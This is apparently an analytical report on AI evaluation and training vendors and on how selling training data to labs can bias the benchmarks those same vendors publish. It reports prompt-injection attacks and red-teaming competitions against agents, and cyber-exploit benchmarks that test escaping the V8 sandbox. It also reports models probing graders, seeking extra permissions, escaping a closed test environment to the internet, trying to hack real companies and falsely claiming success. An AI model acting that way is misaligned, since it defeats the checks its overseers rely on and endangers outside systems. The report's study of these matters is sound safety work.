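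HUD makes tools for building environments. According to SemiAnalysis, its software puts almost any program, such as a game, a browser or a spreadsheet, into a container and gives a model commands for operating it. The software also records every action the model takes, and these records can be used in later training. A customer could use the same package to test a model or to train one. SemiAnalysis does not describe HUD as being hired to test a lab's model and report the result, which is a different business from selling such tools.

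Andon Labs tests models for AI labs. Its founders said in *Reality*, a 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, that they began with tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself. They built tests they thought would be useful, put them on a server and let Anthropic use them for free until it agreed to pay. They became known for Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on the money it makes. They later put a real vending machine run by a model in Anthropic's office, and they say most of the big labs now have one.

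Andon Labs' main customers are AI labs that want to learn how well models work on their own, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*. The company's catalogue, *Explore our Agent Evals for Safety*, offers ready-made and custom tests. On another page, Andon Labs offers to make synthetic documents and questions to "benchmark and improve" a customer's retrieval system, the software that finds relevant documents for a model. That offer is closer to product improvement, but it is not a sale of training environments to a frontier lab. On this evidence, Andon Labs is an evaluator that labs pay for tests. A business simulation that returns a score could clearly be used for training too, but that does not show that the company sells it for that purpose.

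### Data vendors that publish tests

Mercor, which recruits experts to write tasks and rubrics for labs, later began ranking models as well, on a benchmark called APEX-Agents. In his talk, Foody described training GLM 4.7, an open model, on 1,800 tasks from the APEX-Agents dataset, with about $500,000 of computing. Its score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. He did not say whether the tasks used for scoring were separate from those used for training. Even if they were, practice on similar tasks can raise a score a lot, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with their rewritten reasoning questions. Foody said the model also improved on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, and on an older Mercor benchmark without simulated files, which suggests that it learned something useful beyond APEX-Agents tasks.

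He was also open about how leaderboards affect prices. Mercor's customers want to top a particular leaderboard, he said, so Mercor works out what that is worth to them, how many tasks it will take and how much to charge for each. When the leaderboard is Mercor's own, the company both publishes the ranking and sells training tasks that can help labs rise in it. Nothing he said suggests that Mercor alters results for customers, and it would not need to, because a lab that bought good training tasks could rise in the ranking honestly.

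Scale AI was one of the largest data suppliers to the labs, with more than $1.4 billion of revenue in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis. It still produces evaluations. Shao reports that, according to Scale in February 2026, nearly half of its new training data projects included environments.

Surge is another large supplier. SemiAnalysis put its revenue at close to $1 billion a year. It provides experts to labs and, as Barber and Denain note, now also sells environments. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge's customers include the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that Surge's environments helped improve their models. Neither account describes Surge as testing labs' models for outside readers.

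Snorkel AI began in 2019 by selling software for preparing data and now sells finished datasets and environments. It raised $350 million in September at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Snorkel AI, 2026). 張 reports that its revenue run rate had risen within a year from about $20 million to more than $350 million. Labs use its data for both evaluation and training, according to Evertiq's *Snorkel raises $350 million to scale data factory for frontier AI* (2026). Snorkel has also set aside $3 million in grants for public benchmarks, datasets and testing tools. People who build those benchmarks may therefore depend on a training supplier for money even if they sell no training material themselves.

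### Tests and training in one catalogue

The data company Toloka openly sells both evaluations and training environments. Its web page *Evaluate your model, know where you stand* lists four services for AI teams and businesses. A customer can run its model on Toloka's hidden benchmarks and get an automatic report comparing it with frontier models, or pay for experts to study the failures too. It can also license ready-made environments, which Toloka calls RL gyms, in more than ten fields, but the licences are non-exclusive, so competitors can license the same gyms. Alternatively, it can order a custom environment that it owns outright.

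Toloka promises unbiased scores and says that its hidden test sets prevent models from memorising the answers. Hiding the tests protects only the exact questions, so the scores could still mislead if the licensed gyms contain similar tasks or use the same graders. On its page, Toloka cites the realism of its gyms as one reason its hidden benchmarks matter. This suggests that the two share some design, but the page does not specify how much they overlap. To rely on the scores, a buyer would need to know the extent of the overlap and which of the compared models had trained on the gyms.

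### Labs and their employees as owners

張 reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in 2025, which valued the whole company at about $29 billion. SemiAnalysis says that several rival labs then mostly stopped buying from Scale because they did not want Meta to learn which data they most wanted. Vouteau told Shao that labs tell OOAK only what it needs to know, since requesting a certain kind of data may show where a lab is trying to improve its models.

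Some of Scale's staff moved to Meta, including part of its safety and evaluation teams. Scale went on producing evaluations, so a company almost half owned by one frontier lab also measures AI models. The labs' reaction shows that they take a supplier's ownership seriously when their secrets are at risk, but not whether they worried about the fairness of Scale's tests.

In 2026, OpenAI bought Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, including for security flaws. Developers who use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with others now rely on a tool that OpenAI owns.

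Lab employees have also personally invested in suppliers. Dina reports that Bespoke Labs' investors include Jeff Dean of Google DeepMind and people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Researchers from the last three companies also invested in Halluminate, and Patronus AI's backers include leading people at unnamed labs. Charlie Songhurst, who sits on Meta's board, invested in OOAK.

These stakes are personal and give the labs no control over the companies. They could matter if an investor also helps decide what a lab buys. SemiAnalysis reports that researchers on different teams at Google DeepMind drive the purchases of environments. None of the reports says that an investor took part in a lab's decision to buy from a company they partly owned.

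Suppliers and their executives also invest in each other. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown and Mercor's Foody were among the investors in Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces for training agents. Four months later, Mercor agreed to buy Deeptune.

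## Cyber environments and benchmarks: Bugcrowd and Irregular

Bugcrowd and Irregular both test how well AI models can hack, and both say they also contribute to training. Bugcrowd advertises its training product in detail, while Irregular has mentioned its part in training only in passing. Security is one of the easier fields in which to turn tests into training material, because grading an attack can be as simple as checking whether it worked on the target program, whereas grading a legal memo takes a rubric and a person or model to apply it.

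### Why security suits reinforcement learning

A program can check each of the main kinds of security work. A grader can test whether a model has triggered a flaw by running the model's input on the faulty and repaired versions of the software and comparing the results. It can test whether the model has gained control by placing a random value where only a successful attacker could read it. A repair passes if the original attack now fails and the software's ordinary tests still succeed. BountyBench, an academic benchmark by Bhatia, Sivashankar and colleagues, similarly divides its tasks into detect, exploit and patch. It uses 40 real flaws that had earned their finders between $10 and $30,485.

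David Brumley, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and Bugcrowd's chief AI and science officer, warns in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (2026) against using a language model as the grader, because models claim to have hacked the target even when they have not. He compares training a model to teaching a student, who starts with easy problems and moves on to better-defended targets and more advanced skills.

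Taking control of a well-defended program requires several steps, and a grader can give credit for each. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of rollouts with equal scores, so partial credit can let a lab train on a task that its model has never completed. Suppose a model makes eight attempts on a hard target and never gains full control. A pass-or-fail grader gives all eight a zero. A grader that counts 16 steps might give six attempts 5 points and two attempts 9 points. The mean is then 6 and the standard deviation about 1.73, so each of the two better attempts has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58.

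Even an accurate check can reward a model for the wrong behavior. Most real programs contain several flaws, so a model that earns a reward for any crash can keep finding the easiest one. Telling the model where to look removes most of the searching. Writing programs with exactly one flaw has also proved difficult. According to Brumley, DARPA spent $60 million designing a hacking contest for machines, and half of the hand-made challenges still contained flaws their designers did not know about.

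Bugcrowd addresses this by asking the model for every flaw in a program and scoring both the share of known flaws it finds and the share of its submissions that reveal a distinct flaw. Suppose the company knows of three flaws and the model submits five inputs. Two trigger the same known flaw, one triggers another known flaw, one triggers an unknown flaw, and one does nothing. The grader adds the new flaw to its list, bringing the total to four. The model has found three of the four flaws, or 75%, and its five submissions contained three distinct flaws, or 60%. If the reward is the product of the two, as Brumley implied, it is 0.45. The reward would fall if the model stopped at the easiest flaw, which would lower the first figure, or submitted many bad guesses, which would lower the second.

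### What Bugcrowd sells to labs

Bugcrowd's *Cybersecurity RL environments for frontier AI* lists what the model receives at the start of each kind of task. For detection, it gets the source code and the finished program. For exploitation, it also gets a report of the flaw. For patching, it gets the faulty application, a working attack and a set of tests. For the task Bugcrowd calls "audit", it gets the source code and some harmless sample inputs. Another task, "hijack", trains models to go beyond crashing a program and control what it does, according to Bugcrowd's blog. Each environment comes in a container with the code's history up to the faulty version.

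At the launch, Bugcrowd advertised hundreds of thousands of environments, all built from open-source software, and said it used no customer data and no work by the security researchers on its platform. Brumley said in his talk that some companies were receiving up to 10,000 environments a month. Turing's catalogue had only 50 security tasks and was growing by 30 a week, or about 130 a month.

10,000 environments a month would cost $2 million to $20 million at the usual prices Barber and Denain collected, which were $200 to $2,000 a task. Bugcrowd may well charge much less, because its software searches open-source programs for flaws automatically. But even $50 an environment, the bottom of the range Mercor's chief executive gave, would bring in $500,000 a month from one such customer.

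On its product page, Bugcrowd quotes an unnamed head of machine-learning infrastructure at a frontier lab, who says that building even a few hundred environments would have taken the whole team years. Bugcrowd chose this testimonial, so it is weak evidence of how hard the product is to replace. Brumley said that Bugcrowd could not take credit for the models' progress, though he liked to think the company had had some effect on their security skills.

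According to SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches reinforcement learning environments to train AI on real software vulnerabilities* (2026), he co-founded Mayhem Security in 2012, and Bugcrowd uses that firm's technology in the training product. Bugcrowd has raised about $180 million from investors, including $102 million in February 2024.

Many of the environments contain zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. Brumley said that Bugcrowd looks for new flaws so that a model cannot solve a task by remembering a published attack. This improves training, but customers may receive details of flaws that nobody has fixed. He did not say whether Bugcrowd reports the flaws to the maintainers before selling environments that contain them.

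### What ExploitBench measures

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws that are already public and fixed. The model receives the faulty version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the change that fixed it, and has to develop a working attack. The benchmark measures what a model can do with a known flaw, not whether it could have found the flaw. Lee and Brumley chose V8 partly because it is hard to attack. Its sandbox is meant to stop an attacker who has corrupted some of the engine's memory from reaching the rest. Google pays $10,000 for the first working attack on a flaw of this kind.

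The benchmark awards credit for 16 capabilities, which Lee and Brumley group into five tiers, with Tier 5 the lowest. They tested nine models and gave each three attempts at every flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt. A turn is one round of reasoning followed by one use of a tool. The table covers four of the models and gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached a given tier at least once. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was not available to the public at the time.

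| Tier | What the model did | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| 4 | triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| 3 | gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | gained access outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

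A test that stopped at tier 4, as several earlier benchmarks did, would have put GPT-5.5 fairly close to Mythos Preview. The large gap between them appears at the sandbox. An attempt cost $204 on average with Mythos Preview and $51 with GPT-5.5. When Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, it did run its own code on one flaw, in an attempt that cost $17.80.

The grader runs each submission three times with fresh random values and gives credit only if all three runs succeed. Lee and Brumley checked the transcripts and found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address and so would fail when the values changed. In 19 other cases, a model tried to inspect the grader or get extra permissions on the machine. None of these attempts earned credit.

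The flaws are public, so the models' training data may describe them. Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled this out, but some of the results are hard to explain by memorization alone. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic report, quotes Lee on an attack plan that Mythos Preview carried out. He had once discussed the plan privately with another expert, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. Brumley also said that Mythos Preview succeeded on a flaw for which his team knew of no public attack.

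### Different scores for the same models

The published results are inconsistent. Brumley wrote in a Bugcrowd blog post of May 19, 2026 that GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox on around 50% of the flaws. The paper, dated four days earlier, reports that it did so on two of the 41, or 5%. The benchmark's website, Lee and Brumley's *Real exploitation is a ladder*, lists results from more runs and set-ups, but even there GPT-5.5's best set-up got past the sandbox on 10 flaws, or 24%. The figures for full control, where the model ran code of its own choosing, differ even more.

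| Where the figure appears | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, standard set-up | 18 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Benchmark's website, all set-ups together | 21 of 41 | 2 of 41 |
| Brumley's talk | 30 of 41 | 68%, or about 28 of 41 |

A second set-up gives a model more attempts, which explains the difference between 18 and 21 but not GPT-5.5's rise from 2 to about 28. The conference's write-up of the talk describes the conflict as unexplained. It may come from simple mistakes. Brumley told the audience that some of the bars on his slide were wrong, though he said the numbers were correct. The paper and the website are the better sources, because anyone can check them against the published runs of the public models.

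OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this newer model has since scored 100% on the benchmark. Penligent, a security vendor, reproduces OpenAI's results and gives 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. On these, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%. OpenAI obtained Astra's results with a special form of access, not the configuration ordinary customers use.

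Memorisation could explain the large fall from 100% to 39.0%, but so could differences between the two sets of flaws. The 41 original flaws came from a list of V8 flaws known to have been exploited. OpenAI describes the newer flaws as serious, but a full attack may not be possible on every one, so even a model that had memorised nothing could do worse on them. Astra also found and used two unknown flaws during the second test, which shows that it has real skill at this work.

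OpenAI did not link the possible contamination to any training supplier. Training a model on published accounts of the 41 flaws would be enough to cause it, and so would training on the benchmark's containers, which anyone can download with the grader included.

### What the paper discloses about Bugcrowd

The paper's first page gives Brumley's affiliation as Carnegie Mellon University and Bugcrowd, but does not mention that Bugcrowd sells environments that train models in the skill the benchmark measures. A reader unfamiliar with Bugcrowd would probably take it for an ordinary security firm. The environment business already existed at the time. Mayhem was supplying such environments before Bugcrowd bought it in November 2025, and Bugcrowd said in a blog post four days after the date on the paper that it was already working with some of the leading labs.

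The blog post is much more open. "ExploitBench shows the ladder," it says. "Bugcrowd builds the curriculum to climb it." It then describes the five training tasks and invites model developers to get in touch. Brumley also said in his talk that the company uses benchmarks to see where frontier models stop and then builds environments to get them further.

Sources differ in how much they say about this connection. Epoch AI, which tracks the results of many benchmarks, takes its ExploitBench results from the public leaderboard. It credits the benchmark to researchers at Carnegie Mellon and does not mention Bugcrowd, so its readers are not told that the scores come from a training supplier's executive. The benchmark's website calls it a Carnegie Mellon project and gives Brumley's position at Bugcrowd in his biography. Anthropic credits both organisations, and SiliconANGLE reported that Bugcrowd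 was releasing the benchmark.

The sources also disagree about Anthropic's role. According to the paper, Anthropic paid for the use of its models and "had no involvement in the measurements themselves". Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. The website confirms this and explains that Lee and Brumley had no access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore carried out the runs that produced the paper's highest scores.

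This probably did not affect the successes much, since Lee and Brumley could rerun an attack to see whether it worked. It would be harder for them to tell whether a lab had made extra attempts and sent only the best. Anthropic's models had five attempts at each flaw, and Lee and Brumley reduced the risk of such selection by counting the three with the lowest identification numbers instead of the best three.

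Anthropic and OpenAI gave free use of their models and admitted Lee and Brumley to programmes for security researchers. Neither company appears in these sources as a customer for Bugcrowd's training environments. If one is a customer, the benchmark compares a lab that has bought those environments with others that may not have, and readers can't tell.

### How far the benchmark and the product overlap

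Lee and Brumley designed the benchmark with training in mind. They write that labs increasingly use such benchmarks as a source of rewards, and they present their grader's consistency as an advantage for this. They also write that using the same environment code for training and evaluation removes one possible source of mismatch between the two.

The environments Brumley described in his talk work much like ExploitBench. In both, the model retrieves its instructions through a standard interface, reads and writes files inside a container, and submits its attack to an automatic grader. The hijack task covers the same skills as ExploitBench's upper tiers. These similarities don't prove that the two share code, but a model trained in Bugcrowd's environments would already have been trained on a similar format and some of the same skills.

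Bugcrowd does not state in its announcement, blog post or product page that it keeps the 41 flaws out of the training product. V8 is open-source software, so its flaws are among the kinds of material the company uses. Lee and Brumley write in the paper that "we do not withhold CVEs for training purposes" (CVEs are entries in the public catalogue of software flaws). This most naturally means that they did not reserve some flaws for training and others for testing. The statement does not establish that Bugcrowd sells the 41 flaws, but it does not commit the company to excluding them either.

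Such a promise would achieve little anyway, because labs can train on the public containers without paying Bugcrowd. The product is more likely to raise scores through similar tasks, as in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, because Bugcrowd builds its environments to teach the skills that ExploitBench measures. If the environments work, its customers' scores should go up. Part of that rise would be real skill at attacking V8, and the rest might come from familiarity with the interface and with what the grader rewards. Separating the two would require testing a model known to have trained on the product against a different kind of target.

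The strongest defence would be a set of flaws that no model could have seen. The benchmark's website lists the lack of such a set as a limitation and says that a true held-out flaw would have to be private. Lee and Brumley write that they do not intend to keep zero-days for evaluation, but Bugcrowd finds zero-days and puts them in training environments. The two policies may be compatible, since an environment could stay useful after the company has reported the flaw and the maintainers have fixed it, but the training product still uses more recently discovered flaws than the benchmark does.

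An easier remedy would be for Lee and Brumley to keep adding flaws that became public after a model's training data ends, as OpenAI essentially did with its 20 newer flaws. According to the website, adding a flaw to ExploitBench takes little more than pointing the software at the change that fixed it.

### Irregular's tests

Irregular tests models' hacking ability for the labs, which cite the results in system cards. It also publishes some assessments of its own. One of these, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the average success rate on the CyScenarioBench suite rose from 27% to 59%, and that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges in another suite at least once.

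A third test, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws or prepared route to success, so the model may have to discover a new flaw to reach its goal. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but it left most of the medium and hard ones unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category. Memorisation is less likely to help on this kind of test than on ExploitBench, because there may be no published answer. The test also leaves more room for improvement than a benchmark on which the best model already scores 100%.

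Such tests run in the company's main product, which Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) describes as an isolated environment where labs can let their most powerful models attempt extreme scenarios without hiring hundreds of security staff to test them by hand. The cyber ranges that SpecterOps rents out for evaluation serve a similar purpose.

A lab that connects its own model to such an environment could record successful rollouts and train on them, if its contract allowed it. Irregular has not published its contracts, and these sources contain no evidence that a lab has trained on rollouts from Irregular's tests.

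### "Assisting in their training"

Omer Nevo, Irregular's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Globes in September 2026 that the company was enhancing the models' defensive capabilities and "assisting in their training to make them safer". He gave no details of this help in the published quotation, and Globes added none when it repeated the words the next day in its report on the company's fundraising.

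"Defensive capabilities" could mean a model's own robustness or its skill at protecting other people's systems. Irregular might help by supplying environments, sharing records of what went wrong in tests, writing attacks for a model to practise resisting, or advising a lab's staff. Environments similar to CyScenarioBench could raise later test scores considerably, while advice would have little effect. If Irregular helped train a model to stay within the limits of a test and then tested whether the model did so, the company would be checking its own work.

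Nevo's statement establishes that Irregular takes some part in training, but not that it sells RL environments, a claim that appears in none of the other sources here. Nevo says the aim is to make models safer, which would fit robustness training better than teaching models to hack, but this is the company's own description of its work.

### Models that left the test environment

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had reached the internet from Irregular's test environment, which was supposed to be closed. טרבלסי (2026) reported in *המודלים יוצאים משליטה ופורצים לאתרים, והקשר לסטארט־אפ ישראלי* that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic had drawn attention to Irregular by August 6. In mid-September, Google disclosed that a model had tried to hack real companies. According to Globes, Google's models stopped the attack once they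 recognised that the website was real, and no actual damage occurred in most of the labs' cases.

Irregular first said that a single fault in the test environment, which it had already fixed, had caused the three cases known by then, according to וייזברג (2026), in *הסטארט-אפ הישראלי שהגיע לכותרות של CNBC*. The company later accepted part of the responsibility. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reports that Irregular had set up internet access incorrectly, and that the company also blamed a particular arrangement in its customers' software. Experts who spoke to טרבלסי warned more broadly that models had become too powerful for existing monitoring to stop.

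One faulty environment affected four competing labs because they all used the same supplier. Sharing a supplier makes models easier to compare on a common test, but it also means that a mistake by one small company can put several of the most capable models in contact with real systems at about the same time. OpenAI has since said it will give outside testers recommended security controls for running higher-risk evaluations.

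Nevo said that Irregular had lost no clients after the disclosures and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. He spoke before Google's disclosure, so his account does not cover the reaction to that case. He also said that the labs wanted Irregular to lead joint research on how to proceed, and that Google and OpenAI had become clients over the past year. The company had grown to 50 employees.

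On September 23, Globes reported that Irregular was raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation from investors led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital. The terms were not final, and Irregular did not respond to the newspaper's questions about them. Sequoia Capital had led Irregular's previous round.

The labs may have stayed because they accepted that their own software was partly to blame, or because they had few other companies to turn to. If they had few alternatives, Irregular would have some protection when reporting an unwelcome result, because a lab could not easily replace it. Either way, Irregular and its clients shared an interest in attributing what happened to a problem that a change of settings could fix, so there is reason to want an outside account.

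### How the two firms compare

Bugcrowd is more open than Irregular about selling training. Its website lists the tasks, the size of the library and the kind of customer it wants. However, the benchmark paper discloses that Brumley works for Bugcrowd but not what Bugcrowd sells. Irregular's public statements do not identify what it provides for training.

The overlap between test and training is also easier to examine at Bugcrowd than at Irregular. ExploitBench's code, containers and grader are public, as are the transcripts for every model except Mythos Preview. A customer could compare them with the training environments it bought and look for shared flaws, instructions or grading code. Outsiders would first have to find out whether Irregular has a training product to compare with its tests.

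## Attack data and automated attackers: Gray Swan and Alice

Bugcrowd's environments train models to attack software, whereas Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, works mostly on attacks against the models themselves. Alice, an Israeli company formerly called ActiveFence, also attacks models for frontier labs before release.

### How a recorded attack becomes a defence

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to delete a file. The agent deletes the file, and a grader marks the attack as a success. The record of the attack contains most of a training task: the user's request, the hostile message, and the action the agent should have refused. The lab can put the next version of the agent in the same situation and reward it for writing the summary without deleting the file. It can also use the message to train a filter,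 a separate model that reads incoming material and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Either way, the lab has to include ordinary emails, or the agent could earn the full reward by ignoring its inbox.

Attacks that work are much more useful for this than attacks that fail, because GRPO needs groups of attempts with mixed scores. If 0.5% of all attacks succeed against a model and the lab picks attacks at random, at most about 4% of groups of eight attempts will include a successful attack. An attack that succeeds half the time would produce mixed scores in more than 99% of groups. Once the model resists that attack, the lab needs new ones.

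### Arena

Gray Swan's main source of attacks is Arena, a public website where people compete for prizes by making models break their rules. The first competition, in September and October 2024, offered $40,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan counted 631 participants and about 100,000 attempts on 25 models. Chief executive Matt Fredrikson said skilled contestants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

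In spring 2025 Gray Swan ran a larger competition with agents, which can take actions as well as talk. Andy Zou, one of its researchers, described the results in a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025). Participants attacked 50 agents built on models from ten labs, each with its own rules, such as not revealing company data. In a month they made more than 2 million attempts and caused 60,000 violations, and every agent failed. Zou gave the rate as one violation in 25 attempts, though his totals give about one in 33.

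Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined as sponsors, which raised the prize money to $170,000, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. That is less than $3 for each violation, while labs usually pay $200 to $2,000 for a training task. This comparison makes Arena look cheaper than it is, because prizes are only part of a competition's cost and many of the successful attacks are similar. Even so, a competition can produce working attacks far more cheaply than a vendor can write office tasks.

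Gray Swan relaunched the site in October 2026 with a competition offering $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, a developer of open models. Fredrikson told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than tricking a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The best performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's community had grown to about 15,000 people, counted by membership of its chat server, and its *Test Safety at Scale* advertises more than 23,000. The number who take part in a given competition can be much smaller.

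The company also runs private arenas for frontier labs. There, vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without their usual safeguards.

### Thirteen models under attack

In late 2025 Gray Swan held a three-week competition on prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios, which Gray Swan designed with UK AISI and labs including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. The agent used tools such as email or shopping software in 18 scenarios, worked on a programming project in 15, and operated a computer through its screen in 8. In one scenario, a user asked which emails were urgent, and the attacker tried to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

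An attack usually had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored how well the agent's final reply hid that action, since users tend to read the reply and not the log of actions. Gray Swan also hid the models' names so that participants could not single out one developer.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the comparison, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Amazon's models were among the easier ones to break, even though Amazon helped design the scenarios.

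These rates don't translate directly into everyday risk. The attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages real attackers seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit for attacks that get only one exchange with the agent. But the rates also count beginners' attempts and rough drafts, so an expert with a finished attack might succeed far more often than average.

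After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and tried each of them on all 13 models and two others. They worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The 44 of these attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Participants could adapt one model's successful attacks for use on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates but would not easily explain why transfer was so one-sided.

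A lab with a well-defended model therefore gains little from attacks that broke weak ones. The valuable data are the records of the few attacks that broke the strongest model, which are useful to nearly every developer.

### Who gets the records

Gray Swan divided the results of this competition among several groups.

| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Participating labs | attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
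| UK AISI and CAISI | the full dataset |
| The public | the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that failed on every closed model |
| Others, on request | a test on the full benchmark, without the attacks themselves |

Under this arrangement, Anthropic is the only lab that receives the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, although those attacks would help its competitors too. The two government institutes can compare all the models. CAISI, which helped with the method of analysis, plans to use its copy of the data to improve its security tests and to advise on future competitions.

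Dziemian and colleagues write that the sharing is meant "to support robustness research". Training a model to resist the attacks would fit that purpose, though the phrase does not license it. Sponsors expect later models to benefit. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives improving future models and safeguards as one reason the company co-sponsored the October competition. None of these sources records a lab saying that it has trained on Arena attacks.

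Gray Swan uses the 2,679 attacks as a benchmark for prompt injection and keeps most of them from the public. But a participating lab receives all the attacks on its own models and on the four open-weight models, and some of the benchmark's attacks come from those records. If the lab trained on them, its next score on the benchmark would partly reflect memorization.

Gray Swan now publishes its results on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* website, where it says it keeps benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. The site uses version 2.0 of the prompt injection benchmark. Keeping the items private gives less protection if the new version contains attacks that labs already have.

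### One pool of attackers, several tests

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan ran the prompt injection competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026, and Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round. A lab therefore cannot do well in the next round just by memorising the last.

But attackers can reuse old ideas in new scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one person, that together had worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other groups also each came from one person. A model trained on these people's earlier attacks might do better against their next ones without being any harder for anyone else to fool.

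Gray Swan's other tests draw on the same attacks and people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper on the spring 2025 competition, says that Arena continually adds submissions to benchmarks and rankings. Shade, the automated attacker, learned from Arena strategies. For private red teaming, Gray Swan hires Arena's top performers and gives the customer the raw data. Gray Swan's *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet* promises that strategies discovered in Arena will benefit every engagement.

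Gray Swan presents the shared source as an advantage. It does help find failures, because each test includes recent attacks, but it makes measurements of improvement less reliable. If a lab trains on last quarter's Arena records and then hires Gray Swan to run Shade on the new model, Shade will have learned from some of the same records. The lab may then see a large improvement that would not appear in a test with an unrelated attacker. Shade is still harder to prepare for than a fixed list of attacks, because it adapts to the model's responses.

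A test can lose some of its value even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a lab has Shade attack five successive versions of a model 200 times each, and 5% of attacks would succeed against each version in the long run. The measured rates will differ by chance, and the lowest will average about 3.2%. If the lab releases the version with the lowest rate and publishes that rate, the model will look about a third less vulnerable than it is. Running a new test on the chosen version would fix this.

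### What developers report

Developers cite Gray Swan's results as outside evidence. *Gray Swan*, a web summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, lists one test on the ART benchmark, which Gray Swan maintains with UK AISI, and two with Shade. The ART test had 19 scenarios, and Mythos Preview had the lowest attack success rates of the models compared. In the Shade tests, the attacker had up to 200 attempts to refine its approach. The model acted as a programmer in the first test and as a computer user in the second.

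Gray Swan and Anthropic also found and corrected mistakes in ART's grading, and the published figures use the corrected version. This is good practice, and the summary discloses it. The effect on the figures depends on which results the two companies reviewed. Suppose the grader recorded 20 successful attacks in 1,000, but five of those had failed and it missed five others that succeeded. Reviewing only the recorded successes would lower the rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, although the true rate is 2.0%. A lab has more reason to question a recorded success against its own model than to search for one that the grader missed.

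Reflection's report describes Shade and Arena tests of Beam and discloses the sponsorship in its account of the October competition. Neither that account nor the summary of Anthropic's system card mentions whether the developer had trained on earlier Arena attacks. Readers need this information to judge a low attack success rate, because new attacks can succeed much more often than familiar ones.

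### Safety training as a product

Gray Swan's web page for labs also offers developers of open-weight models "weight-level safety training", which changes the model itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model, switch off any filter around it and retrain it to remove its safety behaviour. Gray Swan says its training is harder to remove and barely reduces the model's ability. The method comes from its research on circuit breakers, which train a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful.

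With this offer, Gray Swan presents itself as a potential training supplier. The product is meant to improve robustness, not to teach a dangerous skill. The page lists no customers for it, and the claims about its effectiveness are advertising.

One result on the tracker comes close to a company grading its own work. On December 2, 2026, Gray Swan added a prompt injection score for a version of the open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". The label suggests that Gray Swan had worked on that version. In Gray Swan's November competition, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had been the easiest of 24 models to break, failing in 11.4% of attempts. Labelling the version openly helps readers, but a test by someone else would be better evidence that the changes worked.

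### Zico Kolter's two roles

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, co-founded Gray Swan and is its chief technical adviser, according to Datadog's 2025 conference biography, *Zico Kolter*. He also chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2025) reported that this four-person panel can stop OpenAI from releasing a system the panel considers unsafe.
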